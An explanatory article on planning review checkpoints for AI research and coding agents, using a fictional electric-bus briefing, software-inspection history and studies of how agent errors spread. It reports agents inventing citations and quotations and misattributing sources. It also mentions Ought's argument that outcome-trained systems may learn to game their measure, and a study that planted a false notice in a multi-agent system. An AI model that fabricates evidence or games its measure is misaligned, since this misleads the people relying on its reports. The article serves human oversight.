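# Review checkpoints in delegated AI agent work: checking sources, assumptions and structure before the full draft

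## What a review checkpoint is and where the practice comes from

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, using tools such as web search or a code editor. A person writes a request, and the agent plans, searches, reads and takes notes, then returns a report or a working program. The agent's *trajectory* is the whole sequence of plans, searches, actions and notes on one task. A deep research agent, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations, may open dozens of pages and discard most of them, so its trajectory can be far longer than its report.

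The simplest way to supervise such a task is a *final check*, a single review of the finished product with none before it. A *review checkpoint* is a planned point at which the agent stops and a reviewer inspects its work before the next stage builds on it. The stop is planned because someone who just happens to glance at the screen and interrupt the agent usually does so after the next stage has begun.

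At a checkpoint, the agent produces an *intermediate output* for the reviewer: a source list, a set of assumptions, some open questions or a proposed structure. The reviewer rarely reads the trajectory itself. This makes the review quick, since a source list takes minutes to read, but it also limits what the reviewer can find, because the agent decides what goes into the list.

Review checkpoints differ from the permission prompts that many agents also show, though the two are easy to confuse. A permission prompt protects the person from side effects by having the agent ask before it takes a particular action, such as running a command, deleting a file or sending an email. At a review checkpoint, the person judges whether the work so far is the right basis for what comes next. Someone could approve every web page an agent asks to open and still end up with a report that rests on poor sources,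 because they were never asked to judge the sources as a whole. Carefully reviewing the outline also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder.

### An example: the bus briefing

Suppose an official asks an agent for a ten-page briefing on whether a city should replace its buses with electric ones. The work has five stages, starting with the request and ending with the draft, and something goes wrong at each of the three in between.

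| Stage | What the reviewer can inspect | In the bus briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The official's own wording | Mentions "cost" without defining it |
| Assumptions and questions | Gaps the agent has filled, and gaps it has left open | The agent reads "cost" as purchase price |
| Sources | The list of documents the agent means to rely on | Mostly manufacturers' brochures, with an old study of battery prices |
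| Structure | The outline | No section on depot charging |
| Draft | Ten finished pages | Rests on all of the above |

The second row covers *stated assumptions*, where the agent fills a gap in the request and reports how, and *open questions*, where it leaves the gap for the person to settle. If the agent had written "I take cost to mean purchase price", the official could have corrected it in a sentence. An electric bus typically costs more to buy than a diesel one but less to run, so the choice between purchase price and lifetime cost may well decide the answer.

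The other faults are just as ordinary. Brochures tend to give range and reliability at their most favourable, while an old battery study probably overstates the price of a new bus. The first error favours electric buses and the second counts against them, so the draft could look balanced. Leaving out depot charging removes the chargers, the grid connection and the building work from the decision. The agent can make all these errors without inventing a fact or misquoting a source, so every sentence in the ten pages might match its citation.

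In practice, the stages don't always follow the order in the table. A search may turn up something that changes the question, and then the assumptions need another look. But the general order holds, and it gives the reviewer a natural place to stop between stages.

### Fagan's inspections

Programmers used review checkpoints long before AI agents existed. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a procedure that IBM had applied to large operating systems. The procedure divided programming into a series of operations, each with *exit criteria* that the work had to meet before the operation counted as complete. For instance, a detailed design was ready for inspection when each of its statements would become roughly three to ten instructions of code.

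A team of about four then went through the design before anyone wrote the program. The moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, ran the meeting. The other members were the designer, the tester and the programmer who would write the code. The programmer usually explained the design to the others in his own words. The team noted errors without stopping to solve them. The designer then made the corrections, and the moderator confirmed each one. If the rework touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again. A second inspection followed the same pattern when the code first compiled cleanly.

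Fagan wrote that a checkpoint without exit criteria is "too negotiable to be useful for process control". The remark also applies to a person reviewing an agent's work. A question such as "Are these sources all right?" can easily be answered yes without checking. A criterion such as "the list includes running costs from at least two cities that operate electric buses, and no battery price more than two years old" gives the official something to check, and the list in the example would fail it. *Reviews and inspections*, a later retrospective on the same work, attributes misunderstandings and a good deal of rework to the lack of agreed completion criteria. Without them, members of one development team could hold quite different views of when a part was finished.

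The economic case rested on reducing rework, meaning work done again because an earlier stage was wrong. Fagan put the cost of correcting an error in the early stages at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost in the last half of the process. In his main study, three programmers designed part of an operating system and thirteen coded it. Coding productivity was 23 percent higher than without inspections, after counting the time the inspections took. Per thousand lines of code, the design inspection saved 94 programmer hours and the code inspection saved 51, but a further inspection after unit testing (the testing of each piece separately) took 20 more hours than it saved.

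In a smaller case, two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote a business application of 4,439 statements. An automated estimating program had predicted 62 programmer days, but the work took 46.5, a saving of 25 percent. The inspections found 38 of the 46 errors that eventually came to light, a *detection rate* (the share of real faults that a review finds) of 82 percent. Most of the logic errors among those 38 were omissions from the design rather than mistakes in what it included. The missing charging section in the bus outline is the same type of fault.

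Early review seems likely to save work with agents too, but it doesn't seem safe to assume the savings will be the same size. The Aetna saving is measured against a forecast for a single project, and Fagan warned that IBM's results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation. For systems programming, one of his inspections also took four people 90 to 100 hours of combined time. The tenfold to hundredfold ratio reflects programmers redoing their work by hand, whereas an agent can rewrite ten pages in minutes. The official still has to spend time discovering that the draft has the wrong basis and then reading a new one.

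### Grove's rough drafts

In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove of Intel applied a similar rule from the factory to office work. He explained production through an imaginary breakfast business and advised managers to detect and fix any problem "at the lowest-value stage possible". It costs least to reject a rotten egg on delivery, before anyone has cooked or served it.

He then applied the rule to delegated work, saying that a manager who has delegated a report should review the rough draft before the subordinate spends time polishing it. The manager remains responsible for the result after handing over the task, and "delegation without follow-through is abdication".

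Grove wanted managers to review work before it was polished. A reader can see which parts of a human subordinate's rough draft are still unsettled, but a language model tends to write fluent prose at the first attempt. For an agent, the corresponding low-value stage therefore comes before the first draft, at the source list or the outline.

Grove also argued that a manager who examines everything is meddling, and that subordinates who know someone will check all their work stop feeling responsible for it. The point about responsibility concerns human motivation and may not apply to agents, but the point about meddling does, since the manager's time is limited in either case. Grove recommended varying the amount of checking with the subordinate's experience of the specific task and past performance on it, and going into details only at random. By that standard, an agent's twenty good summaries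 of council meetings would not justify a lighter review of its briefing on bus procurement.

### Ought's case for supervising process

*The spectrum* (2022) makes the argument for AI systems, which neither Fagan nor Grove was writing about. Ought, the research organisation that wrote it, worked on AI for scientific literature review. Ought placed machine learning systems on a line between two extremes. At the process end, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning at each step. At the outcome end, developers optimise the whole system against a measure of its final results, and people need not be able to understand its parts. Ought argued that supervising process is better but expected most systems to fall somewhere in between.

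It gave two reasons. The first is that for many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts and policy decisions, nobody can observe the outcome in time to learn from it. Engineers likewise had no record of similar telescopes when they built the James Webb Space Telescope. They expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. The second reason is that a system trained to score well on a measure of results may learn to game the measure, which becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

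The first reason fits the bus briefing well. The city will not know for years whether the advice was good, and it is hard to tell from reading a ten-page document whether it is right. The official therefore has to judge it largely by how the agent produced it. Ought worked through a comparable case, in which a person wonders whether to take iron supplements. The person first clarifies the question, including which kind of iron to consider and what benefit they hope for. They then search for candidate papers and screen each one for relevance, study design and risk of bias. Only the studies that pass go into the summary. If none pass, the person relaxes the question and searches again. Each step produces something that another person could inspect before the next step starts.

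Ought, however, was concerned with how developers build and train systems, whereas a user applies a review checkpoint to one run of an existing system. According to the essay, end-to-end training tends to improve the overall score while the separate components lose their meaning, and structured systems had already lost to systems trained that way in computer vision and language processing. This matters to the user because approving an intermediate output is useful only to the extent that the later work depends on it, and an agent trained end to end may produce a sensible outline on request without relying on it much when it writes.

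### What current products show before they start

As of late 2026, OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents both offer a checkpoint before the search begins. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the system may ask clarifying questions, and the user can then review and edit a proposed research plan. The user can also restrict the search to chosen websites, or prioritize those sites while still allowing the agent to search the rest of the web. During the run, users can follow the agent's progress and change its direction, according to OpenAI's release note of 10 February 2026, preserved in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026).

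Google's agent works in much the same way. At launch, Engadget's *Google's Gemini Deep Research tool is here* described a multi-step plan for the user to approve. In Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, the product team recommends starting with a simple question and using the "Edit plan" option to adjust the resulting plan.

At a *blocking* checkpoint, the agent waits for an answer; at a *non-blocking* one, it continues under a stated assumption until the answer comes. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* reported a countdown on ChatGPT's Start button that began the research automatically if the user changed nothing within 60 seconds. This plan review is therefore blocking for one minute, and a user who is away during that time has in effect approved the plan.

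The official could catch some of the faults in the bus briefing by reviewing a research plan. A line such as "compare the purchase prices of diesel and electric buses" would show how the agent had interpreted "cost", and an official who knows about depots might notice that no step covers charging. The brochures are harder to catch at this stage because the agent has not found them yet. Limiting the search to named websites helps only a user who already knows where the good evidence is. To review the actual sources, the official can ask for a source list before asking for the briefing.

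Many coding agents have a similar setting, usually called *plan mode*, in which the agent reads the existing code and proposes changes before it edits anything. Developers can also build their own checkpoints between stages. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, teaches students to have one agent write its evidence to a file, which a second agent then uses to build the program. A short receipt with the file lists the claim, the evidence for it and any open questions. If the evidence is missing, the next stage can reject the handoff before any more work is done. This check applies Fagan's exit criterion in a form that a script can test.

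In research on agents, *iReDev* (Jin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended review checkpoints to the stage before any code exists. Its six agents write a software project's requirements in a series of documents, which people confirm or refine along the way. On ten software systems, the framework produced better requirements documents than rival frameworks did, but the comparison tested the framework as a whole, so it does not show how much the human confirmation contributed. Jin and colleagues added the confirmation step because they thought existing multi-agent systems for software development did too little to involve the people whose needs the software has to meet.

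## How an early error spreads into the finished draft

The agent's first mistake in the bus briefing is to read "cost" as purchase price, which takes up only one line of its notes. It then searches for what electric buses cost to buy and finds tender announcements, price lists and manufacturers' brochures. Studies of electricity, maintenance and battery replacement use other words, so few of them turn up. The agent's notes now contain plenty about prices and almost nothing about running costs, which makes "Price comparison" an obvious choice of section for the outline. In the recommendation, the agent weighs the higher price of electric buses against their lower emissions and advises the city to wait.

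Each step after the first was reasonable given the one before. The agent never went back to ask what the official meant, because from the second step onward it treated the purchase price as part of the task. A *root error* is the first error in such a chain, on which the later ones depend.

More work comes to depend on the root error as the agent goes on. While the assumption is still a line in the notes, it can be corrected without changing anything else. After the search, correcting it means searching again. After the draft, someone also has to work out which passages depend on the assumption, and some of those don't mention cost. For instance, a sentence about how many buses the city could replace each year depends on the purchase price, because the price determines how many buses the budget covers. The section on emissions might need no changes.

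The error is then hard to see in the finished draft. The notes may have included the phrase "taking cost to mean purchase price", but the draft includes only the statement that electric buses cost more than diesel ones, which is true and would pass a citation check. Nothing in the draft shows that the searches missed other studies. An official who knows the field may notice the gap, but someone who asked for the briefing because they didn't know the field probably won't.

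### Ten steps at 90 percent

A simple formula is often used to model this process. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and the task has *n* steps, the share of error-free runs is *p* to the power *n*. At 90 percent per step, about 35 percent of ten-step runs are error-free. At 99 percent per step, the share rises to 90 percent for ten steps but is only 37 percent for a hundred.

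*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. By the formula, half of all runs are still free of errors after six or seven steps at 90 percent accuracy, and after about 69 steps at 99 percent.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. It also treats all errors as equally serious, so a misspelt street name makes a run count as failed, just as a misread question does.

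An early error can make later errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested language models on long tasks, giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, and models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Using larger models did not fix this. Letting models reason before they answered reduced it, so agents that reason at length may be less affected.

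This tendency to make more errors after the first doesn't lower the 35 percent share of runs without errors, because that share depends only on the agent's accuracy before its first mistake. It adds errors to the other 65 percent. Under the formula, a ten-step run that goes wrong contains about 1.5 errors on average, and the true number is higher if one error makes the next more likely. A decline in accuracy from length alone would also lower the 35 percent.

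Self-correction has the opposite effect. If later steps repair half of all errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 5 percent per step, and about 60 percent of ten-step runs end with no errors. If they repair nine out of ten, about 90 percent of runs end with none. The result depends as much on the repair rate as on the error rate, and the repair rate surely differs from one error to another. An agent that miscopies a battery price may find the right one in its next source, but if it wrongly assumes that the official wanted bus prices, nothing it reads about those prices will contradict that assumption.

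### DeepHalluBench

Most tests of deep research agents score only the final answer or report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also scored the steps leading up to it. They split each run into individual claims and planned actions, then checked these against the documents the agent had retrieved. They ran their 100-question benchmark, DeepHalluBench, on agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen and Grok, and on an open-source agent from Salesforce.

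The researchers chose difficult questions. They had two other open-source agents attempt candidate questions from three existing benchmarks, then kept the 25 from each benchmark with the highest average error scores. They made 25 more by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable questions so that they had no correct answer. Error rates on everyday requests are probably lower than the reported rates.

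| Error type | What counts | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A claim that no retrieved document supports (fabrication), or one that the cited document does not support (misattribution) | Fabrication: 9.8% of claims (Perplexity) to 15.1% (Grok). Misattribution: 7.5% (OpenAI) to 21.4% (Salesforce) |
| Noise-induced | Neglect of relevant evidence that the agent had retrieved | 0.10 (Salesforce) to 0.48 (Grok), on a scale from 0 to 1 |
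| Intent | A planned action that departs from the request, or a condition in the request that no action addresses | Departures: 0.4% of actions (Gemini) to 3.9% (OpenAI). Neglected conditions: 4.2% (OpenAI) to 28.5% (Salesforce) |
| Propagation | A planned action that is plausible in itself but builds on an earlier false claim | 0.2% of actions (Perplexity) to 1.8% (Qwen) |

Grok's interface does not show its plans, so Grok has no results for intent or propagation. The misreading of "cost" might not appear in any row of the table. The official never stated a condition about running costs, so the agent did not neglect one.

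Zhan and colleagues also grouped errors into chains for three agents (Gemini, OpenAI and Salesforce). They linked an earlier error to a later one when the earlier claim logically implied the later one, or when the agent planned an action based on a false claim. They then traced each chain back to its root error and recorded which third of the trajectory it fell in. For the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57 percent of the errors that started chains fell in the first third. Salesforce's agent had fewer of these errors early, and more than 40 percent of its errors fell in the last third. Giving it a stronger language model on 20 of the questions hardly changed the share in the last third, so the cause seems to be how the agent organises its work.

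If chain-starting errors were spread evenly, a third of them would fall in the first third of the run, so 57 percent is a clear concentration. Part of it follows from the method, though, because an early error has more of the run left in which later errors can be linked to it. The researchers call these links potential dependencies, and a false claim that the agent repeats in other words would also count as one. The figure measures where chains begin, not how many errors start a chain or how much harm a chain does to the report. The 40 percent for Salesforce's agent isn't directly comparable, since it refers to errors in general, but it does suggest that a checkpoint in the first third of that agent's run would come before a large share of its mistakes.

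The low propagation rates don't rule out a cascade. At most 1.8 percent of planned actions build on a false claim, but this rate counts only actions, so it misses false claims that lead to other false claims in the notes or the report. Its denominator also includes every action in the run, even those unrelated to any error. Human annotators checked 20 further trajectories, which contained about 155 planned actions each. At that length, the rates amount to between a third of an action and nearly three actions per run. One misdirected search can be harmless, but it matters if it supplies the main table.

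Rates this small are also hard to measure reliably. The automatic claim checker was right 95.2 percent of the time on one standard fact-checking set and 87.3 percent on another, which covered scientific claims. Mislabeling one scientific claim in eight could easily shift a result near 1 percent. Annotators initially found discrepancies in 71 percent of the units they reviewed, and in about 4 percent after three rounds of refinement. But the researchers refined the evaluator on the same 20 trajectories, so the 4 percent is probably too low. The measurements are probably too imprecise to compare agents on propagation, but the conclusion that propagation is uncommon seems safe enough.

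Two other results from the benchmark show how early work can shape a report without introducing a false claim. The agents used documents they retrieved late much less than those they retrieved early, and they tended to neglect useful evidence more towards the end, even when the documents were becoming more relevant. They also favoured information that was repeated across passages. Among the most relevant quarter of the material, they ignored 84 percent of the small groups of similar passages and 74 percent of the large ones. If the bus agent begins with brochures that all repeat the same range figure, a single report of a transit authority's winter experience, found in the fortieth search, may make little difference.

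The agents made more errors of most kinds on questions with one short answer than on requests for a report. Zhan and colleagues think this is partly because an agent writing a report can draw on broad information, which masks gaps in what it found. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the missing running costs in the bus briefing. Reviewers can look for such gaps by reading the trajectory instead of the report, but this is slow. Each annotator took 25 to 50 hours to go through the 20 trajectories, or an hour and a quarter to two and a half hours per run.

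### When errors spread between agents, and when they fade

Some research agents, including Salesforce's, divide a task among several agents that pass work to one another. To see how an error spreads through such a system, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one in systems built with six common multi-agent software frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents relied on it. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

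In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some systems with a reviewer agent. How fast the error spread depended on how the agents were arranged. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time, but when a central agent distributed the work, nearly all the others adopted it at once. In two frameworks with a central agent, where the error started mattered even more. An error that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 15.9 percent in one framework and 9.7 percent in the other.

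Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim among agents with two rates. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to a given neighbour with probability β and drops it with probability δ. Early on, the claim spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ rises as more agents read one another's output. When the researchers fitted this model to four arrangements of agents, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents in these experiments almost never dropped the false claim once they had adopted it.

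The researchers also varied when the error was corrected. On average, a correction at the second message came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, one at the fourth after 2.9 rounds, and one at the sixth after 3.9. They take this as a sign of growing resistance to correction, but the measure counts only the contaminated work done before the correction. It confirms that more work rests on an older error, but it doesn't show whether later corrections were less successful.

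Errors can also fade as an answer passes between models. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three language models on ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model after the first received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. In chains of three, a score for unsupported content (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The study also tracked individual claims from one answer to the next. The later model corrected the error in 35.2 percent of cases, weakened it in 19.4 percent, repeated it unchanged in 21.3 percent and made it worse in 7.3 percent.

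Some of this improvement came from differences between the models rather than from the chain. The averages for each model match those for each position exactly, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and a Llama model with a lower error score always wrote third. But reading earlier answers also seems to have helped, because GPT-5.3's error score was between 0.326 and 0.338 when it wrote last, compared with 0.418 when it wrote first. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three because the later models removed errors but also deleted or distorted some true statements.

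The two studies differ in whether the later agents had other information to check the error against. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis can recognise the mistake because it has learned the subject from elsewhere. The agents in the first study had no other information about the project's data sources, and the planted notice was in instructions that the first agent was supposed to follow. The bus briefing contains errors of both kinds. The agent might well correct an absurd figure for a bus's range when it revises its notes, since it has read other figures. The assumption about cost is more like the planted notice, because it comes at the start of the task as if it were an instruction and the agent can check it only with the official.

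### Whether a late fix costs more

Software engineers have long believed that errors become far more expensive to fix the longer they stay in a project. The usual evidence is a curve from Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. For large projects, the curve shows the cost of a fix rising about a hundredfold before delivery. Boehm also published a flatter curve for small projects, which people seem to cite less often. Fagan's ratio of ten to a hundred comes from the same period.

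In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the belief and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related work. They counted nine sources with real project data, including the four behind the curve, but most of the figures were no longer available to inspect. One widely copied table listed nine "studies" of the effect, but four were invented examples and only one was based on real projects.

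The researchers then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. For each error, they recorded the stage at which it arose, the stage at which it was removed and the working time the removal took. Requirements errors took a median of 13 minutes to remove during the requirements review, 10 minutes during unit testing and 24 minutes during testing of the whole system. Design errors took 11 minutes at the design review and 14 at acceptance testing, when users try the product. The only statistically significant difference was a threefold increase in removal time for planning errors that survived until unit testing.

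These results are strong evidence against the hundredfold curve as a general law, but perhaps weaker evidence against early review. Half the projects lasted about two months or less, and none of the data cover the time after delivery. Every team used the Team Software Process, which prescribes Fagan-style inspections, and the teams removed 44 percent of their errors before coding. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method. The study therefore shows that late fixes were quick for teams that had already reviewed their work early, but it had no comparison group of teams that waited for a final check. Fix times also varied so much within each stage that the study could have missed a moderate increase.

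Both datasets describe human programmers. Late fixes are harder for agents too if two conditions hold. First, more work must come to rest on the error as time passes, which clearly happens with agents, as the planted notice showed. Second, that work must be laborious to redo. Menzies and colleagues suggest that modern tools may have flattened the curve by making changes easier, and an agent's quick rewrites should flatten it further.

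The official's reading time remains, at, say, three minutes per page. Correcting the assumption at the start takes perhaps a minute, while correcting it after the draft takes another half hour of reading, however quickly the agent works. That thirty-to-one ratio is similar to Boehm's, though here it comes from the length of the document rather than the difficulty of the repair. The agent could cut the reading time by changing only the affected passages and marking them, but the official would then have to trust that it had found them all, including the sentence about how many buses the city can replace each year.

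All this assumes that someone finds the error while the briefing is still a draft. In a workshop that Menzies and colleagues cite, participants from IBM and Toshiba reported that fixes after delivery cost 117 and 137 times as much as early ones in large projects, but they supplied no checkable data. The equivalent for the city is learning about the running costs after it has signed a contract for new diesel buses, when rewriting the briefing no longer helps.

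## Reviewing the source list

The source list is usually the first intermediate output that shows what the agent has found rather than what it plans to do. In the bus briefing, the official can see from the list that most of the evidence comes from manufacturers. The official also has a second chance to notice the misreading of "cost", because an agent that took the word to mean purchase price will have collected price lists.

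### What to ask for

Titles and links alone don't tell the official enough. A useful entry for the old battery study might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the battery study |
|---|---|
| Author, date and type | University research group, 2019, journal article |
| Claim it is to support | The price of a replacement bus battery |
| Passage relied on | The sentence in the abstract that gives a price per kilowatt-hour, copied word for word |
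| How much the agent read | Only the abstract, as an excerpt in the search results |

Without opening the article, the official can see that the price is seven years old and that the agent may not know whether it applies to buses or cars.

The most useful items to list for each source are the claim it supports and the supporting passage. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that finished reports should link every key claim to specific evidence, because readers can't tell from a log of the agent's actions which evidence supports which claim.

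The agent should copy the passage rather than summarise it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of each stage in three open-source deep research systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 percent of the passages copied from a single document had a fault, compared with 62 percent of sentences in summaries of several documents and 70.8 percent in the research notes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a copied passage could fail only by losing its context, while a summary also failed if its citations were missing or incomplete. But a copied passage is still easier to check, because the official can search for its exact words.

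The entry should record how much of the source the agent read. Search engines return short excerpts, and an agent can cite a page after reading only the excerpt. An excerpt might give a bus's range as 400 kilometres but leave out the detail, in the next sentence, that the test took place in mild weather with the heating off. The agent could be wrong when it says it opened a page, so a log of visited pages is better evidence if the product keeps one.

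The official also needs to know which searches the agent ran and what it looked for but didn't find. If no source on the list gives running costs, perhaps nobody has published them or the agent never searched for them. In the bus briefing, every search includes "price" or "purchase", so the official can see that the agent never searched for running costs.

### Five checks, in order

Suppose the agent returns twenty entries: twelve manufacturers' brochures, five news articles about bus purchases, the battery study, a national report on vehicle emissions and a report from one transit authority.

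The official should first check what the source list is missing, because there is little point in verifying twelve brochures if the next search will replace most of them. Before reading the list, the official should write down what evidence would settle the question, since it is easy to judge only the twenty entries on the list. That evidence might include what other cities have paid to run electric buses, what chargers and a grid connection cost, and how far the buses travel in winter. The transit authority's report may cover winter range, but nothing on the list covers the rest. The official therefore explains that "cost" means lifetime cost and asks for another search.

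The official can check whether the sources are independent. Three of the news articles may take their range figure from the same press release, and if so, they add no evidence beyond the manufacturer's own claim. The official can ask the agent to trace each important figure to whoever first measured it, then count those origins instead of the documents. Even separate origins can share an interest, as the twelve manufacturers do in reporting a long range. Repeated claims need particular attention because Zhan and colleagues found that agents tend to favour information that recurs across passages.

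The reviewer checks whether the sources are current. The date of the data matters more than the date of publication, since a news article from 2026 may quote a battery price from 2019. The acceptable age depends on the subject. Two years is a sensible limit for battery prices, but a much older map of the city's bus routes may still be accurate.

The reviewer should check that each source exists and that its title, author and date match the entry. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's agent cited a real paper on the right subject but credited it to a researcher who did not write it.

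Software can do much of this check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, built a tool that tests each link and looks up dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. When three models used it while answering 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from between 4.9 and 16 percent to below 1 percent for each model. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, often because a website blocked it or required payment. An agent with a link checker also doesn't necessarily use it well. A smaller model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

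A person still has to check what the software flags. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three major conference series on language technology for references to works that don't exist. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but manual checks confirmed an invented reference in only 295. Most of the false alarms came from errors in reading the PDFs and matching titles.

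To check whether the passage supports the claim, the official opens the document, finds the passage and reads the text around it. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a faulty citation that would pass every automatic test of whether the source exists. A model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective and cited a real, indexed article, but the article was an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct and the model had named the right trial, so only the citation was wrong.

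### How many sources to check

Checking support might take five minutes per source, or an hour and forty minutes for the whole list. The official may decide to check only some of the entries. If a share *q* of the sources is bad and the official checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one bad source is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If a fraction *q* of the sources are bad, each check has a 1 − *q* probability of finding a good source, and the probability that all *k* checks find good sources is (1 − *q*)^*k*. When 10 percent of the sources are bad, seven checks have a 52 percent chance of finding at least one bad source, and twenty-two checks have a 90 percent chance.

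The formula assumes a very long list. On a list of twenty with two bad sources, seven checks would find at least one of them 59 percent of the time, slightly more than the formula's 52 percent, because the official never checks the same source twice. The formula also assumes that the official recognises every bad source. If the official recognised only 70 percent of them, the formula's figure would fall from 52 percent to about 40.

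Seven good sources in a row are weak evidence that the list is sound. A reviewer would see this result 48 percent of the time if a tenth of the sources were bad, and 5 percent of the time even if about 35 percent were bad.

Random checks are even worse at finding a rare fault. Among the papers in which Sakai and colleagues confirmed an invented reference, about two-thirds had only one or two flagged references. A typical paper in their collection cited 39 works. A reviewer who checks ten of 39 references at random will find the only invented one about a quarter of the time.

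The official can do better than random checks by starting with the sources without which the recommendation might change. Suppose four of the twenty sources are in this group, and one of the four is bad. Seven random checks would include the bad source only 35 percent of the time, whereas checking those four first would always include it and leave time for three more. Random sampling is as likely to pick the source for the number of seats as the source for battery prices, although an error in battery prices would do far more damage.

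It makes sense to choose the remaining three at random, because the official may have misjudged which sources matter. If any of the seven is invented, the official should check the whole list, since the agent may have invented others.

### What audits have found

Agents differ widely in how often they invent links. Rao and colleagues tested links in reports that two deep research agents from 2025 wrote on 100 research questions. They classed 13.3 percent of 11,309 links from Google's agent as invented, and 3.5 percent of 4,121 from OpenAI's. A link counted as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page, so a dead link to a real page that the archive had never saved would also count. Of the links from OpenAI's agent, 10.1 percent were dead, but about two-thirds of these had archived copies. A dead link is therefore a reason to look for the document elsewhere before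 rejecting the source.

Citations that do not support their claims seem to be more common than invented ones. Jeong examined 4,863 citations by three models that used search tools to answer open questions in biomedicine. No record was found for 0.7 percent of the citations, and 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the claim. A language model judged support from titles and abstracts, and a second model put the rate at 10.6 percent. In a small check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer unsupportive citations, and experts have not yet reviewed the results.

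In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases.

Much of the gap between these audits probably comes from how they define support. Jeong had a separate category for partial support, while Onweller and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported if the language model judging it was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which could penalise a report for claims the citation wasn't meant to cover. The misattribution rates in DeepHalluBench are closer to Jeong's. The true rate for an ordinary report is hard to determine, but all these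 figures are high enough to make checking worthwhile.

Longer searches may make the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The reports with only two calls probably contained few citations, which would make the starting figures unreliable. Between 10 and 100 calls, the declines were smaller, from 46 to 37 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 74 to 59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Still, a long search is no reason for the official to check less.

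These audits check whether sources exist and whether they support the claims, which are the last two checks in the procedure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. All twelve brochures could pass these audits and still be a poor basis for the briefing.

Many invented references can survive a review of the finished text, as happens in scientific publishing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared the share of untraceable references in 2.5 million papers before and after language models came into wide use. They used the increase to estimate that four large archives would gain about 147,000 invented references in 2025. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals, and estimated that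 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after publication. Journal reviewers often don't check reference lists, so this figure mostly reflects a lack of checking rather than an inability to spot invented references.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties, and it published the report in July 2025. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law, discovered the errors. He read that a law professor he knew of had written a book far outside her field. He had never heard of the book, and it did not exist. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported three nonexistent academic references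 and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of the price of 440,000 Australian dollars.

A review of the source list would probably have caught the book, provided the book was on the list. If the reviewer had asked for the passage the agent relied on, the agent would have had to invent one, and the reviewer would then have failed to find the book. Even random checks might have been enough. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, counted 141 citations in the original report and judged 20 of them probably invented. At that rate, fifteen random checks would find at least one invented citation about 90 percent of the time. The company has an interest in a high count, but even at half that rate, about thirty checks would give roughly the same chance.

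The court quotation would have been harder to catch because the case was real. According to a newspaper article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the quotation did not appear in the judge's orders, which contain no paragraph 25 or 26. In three places, the report gave the case a number that belongs to an unrelated migration case. A reviewer could have found the false quotation in minutes by looking for the cited paragraph, but not by only confirming that the case existed.

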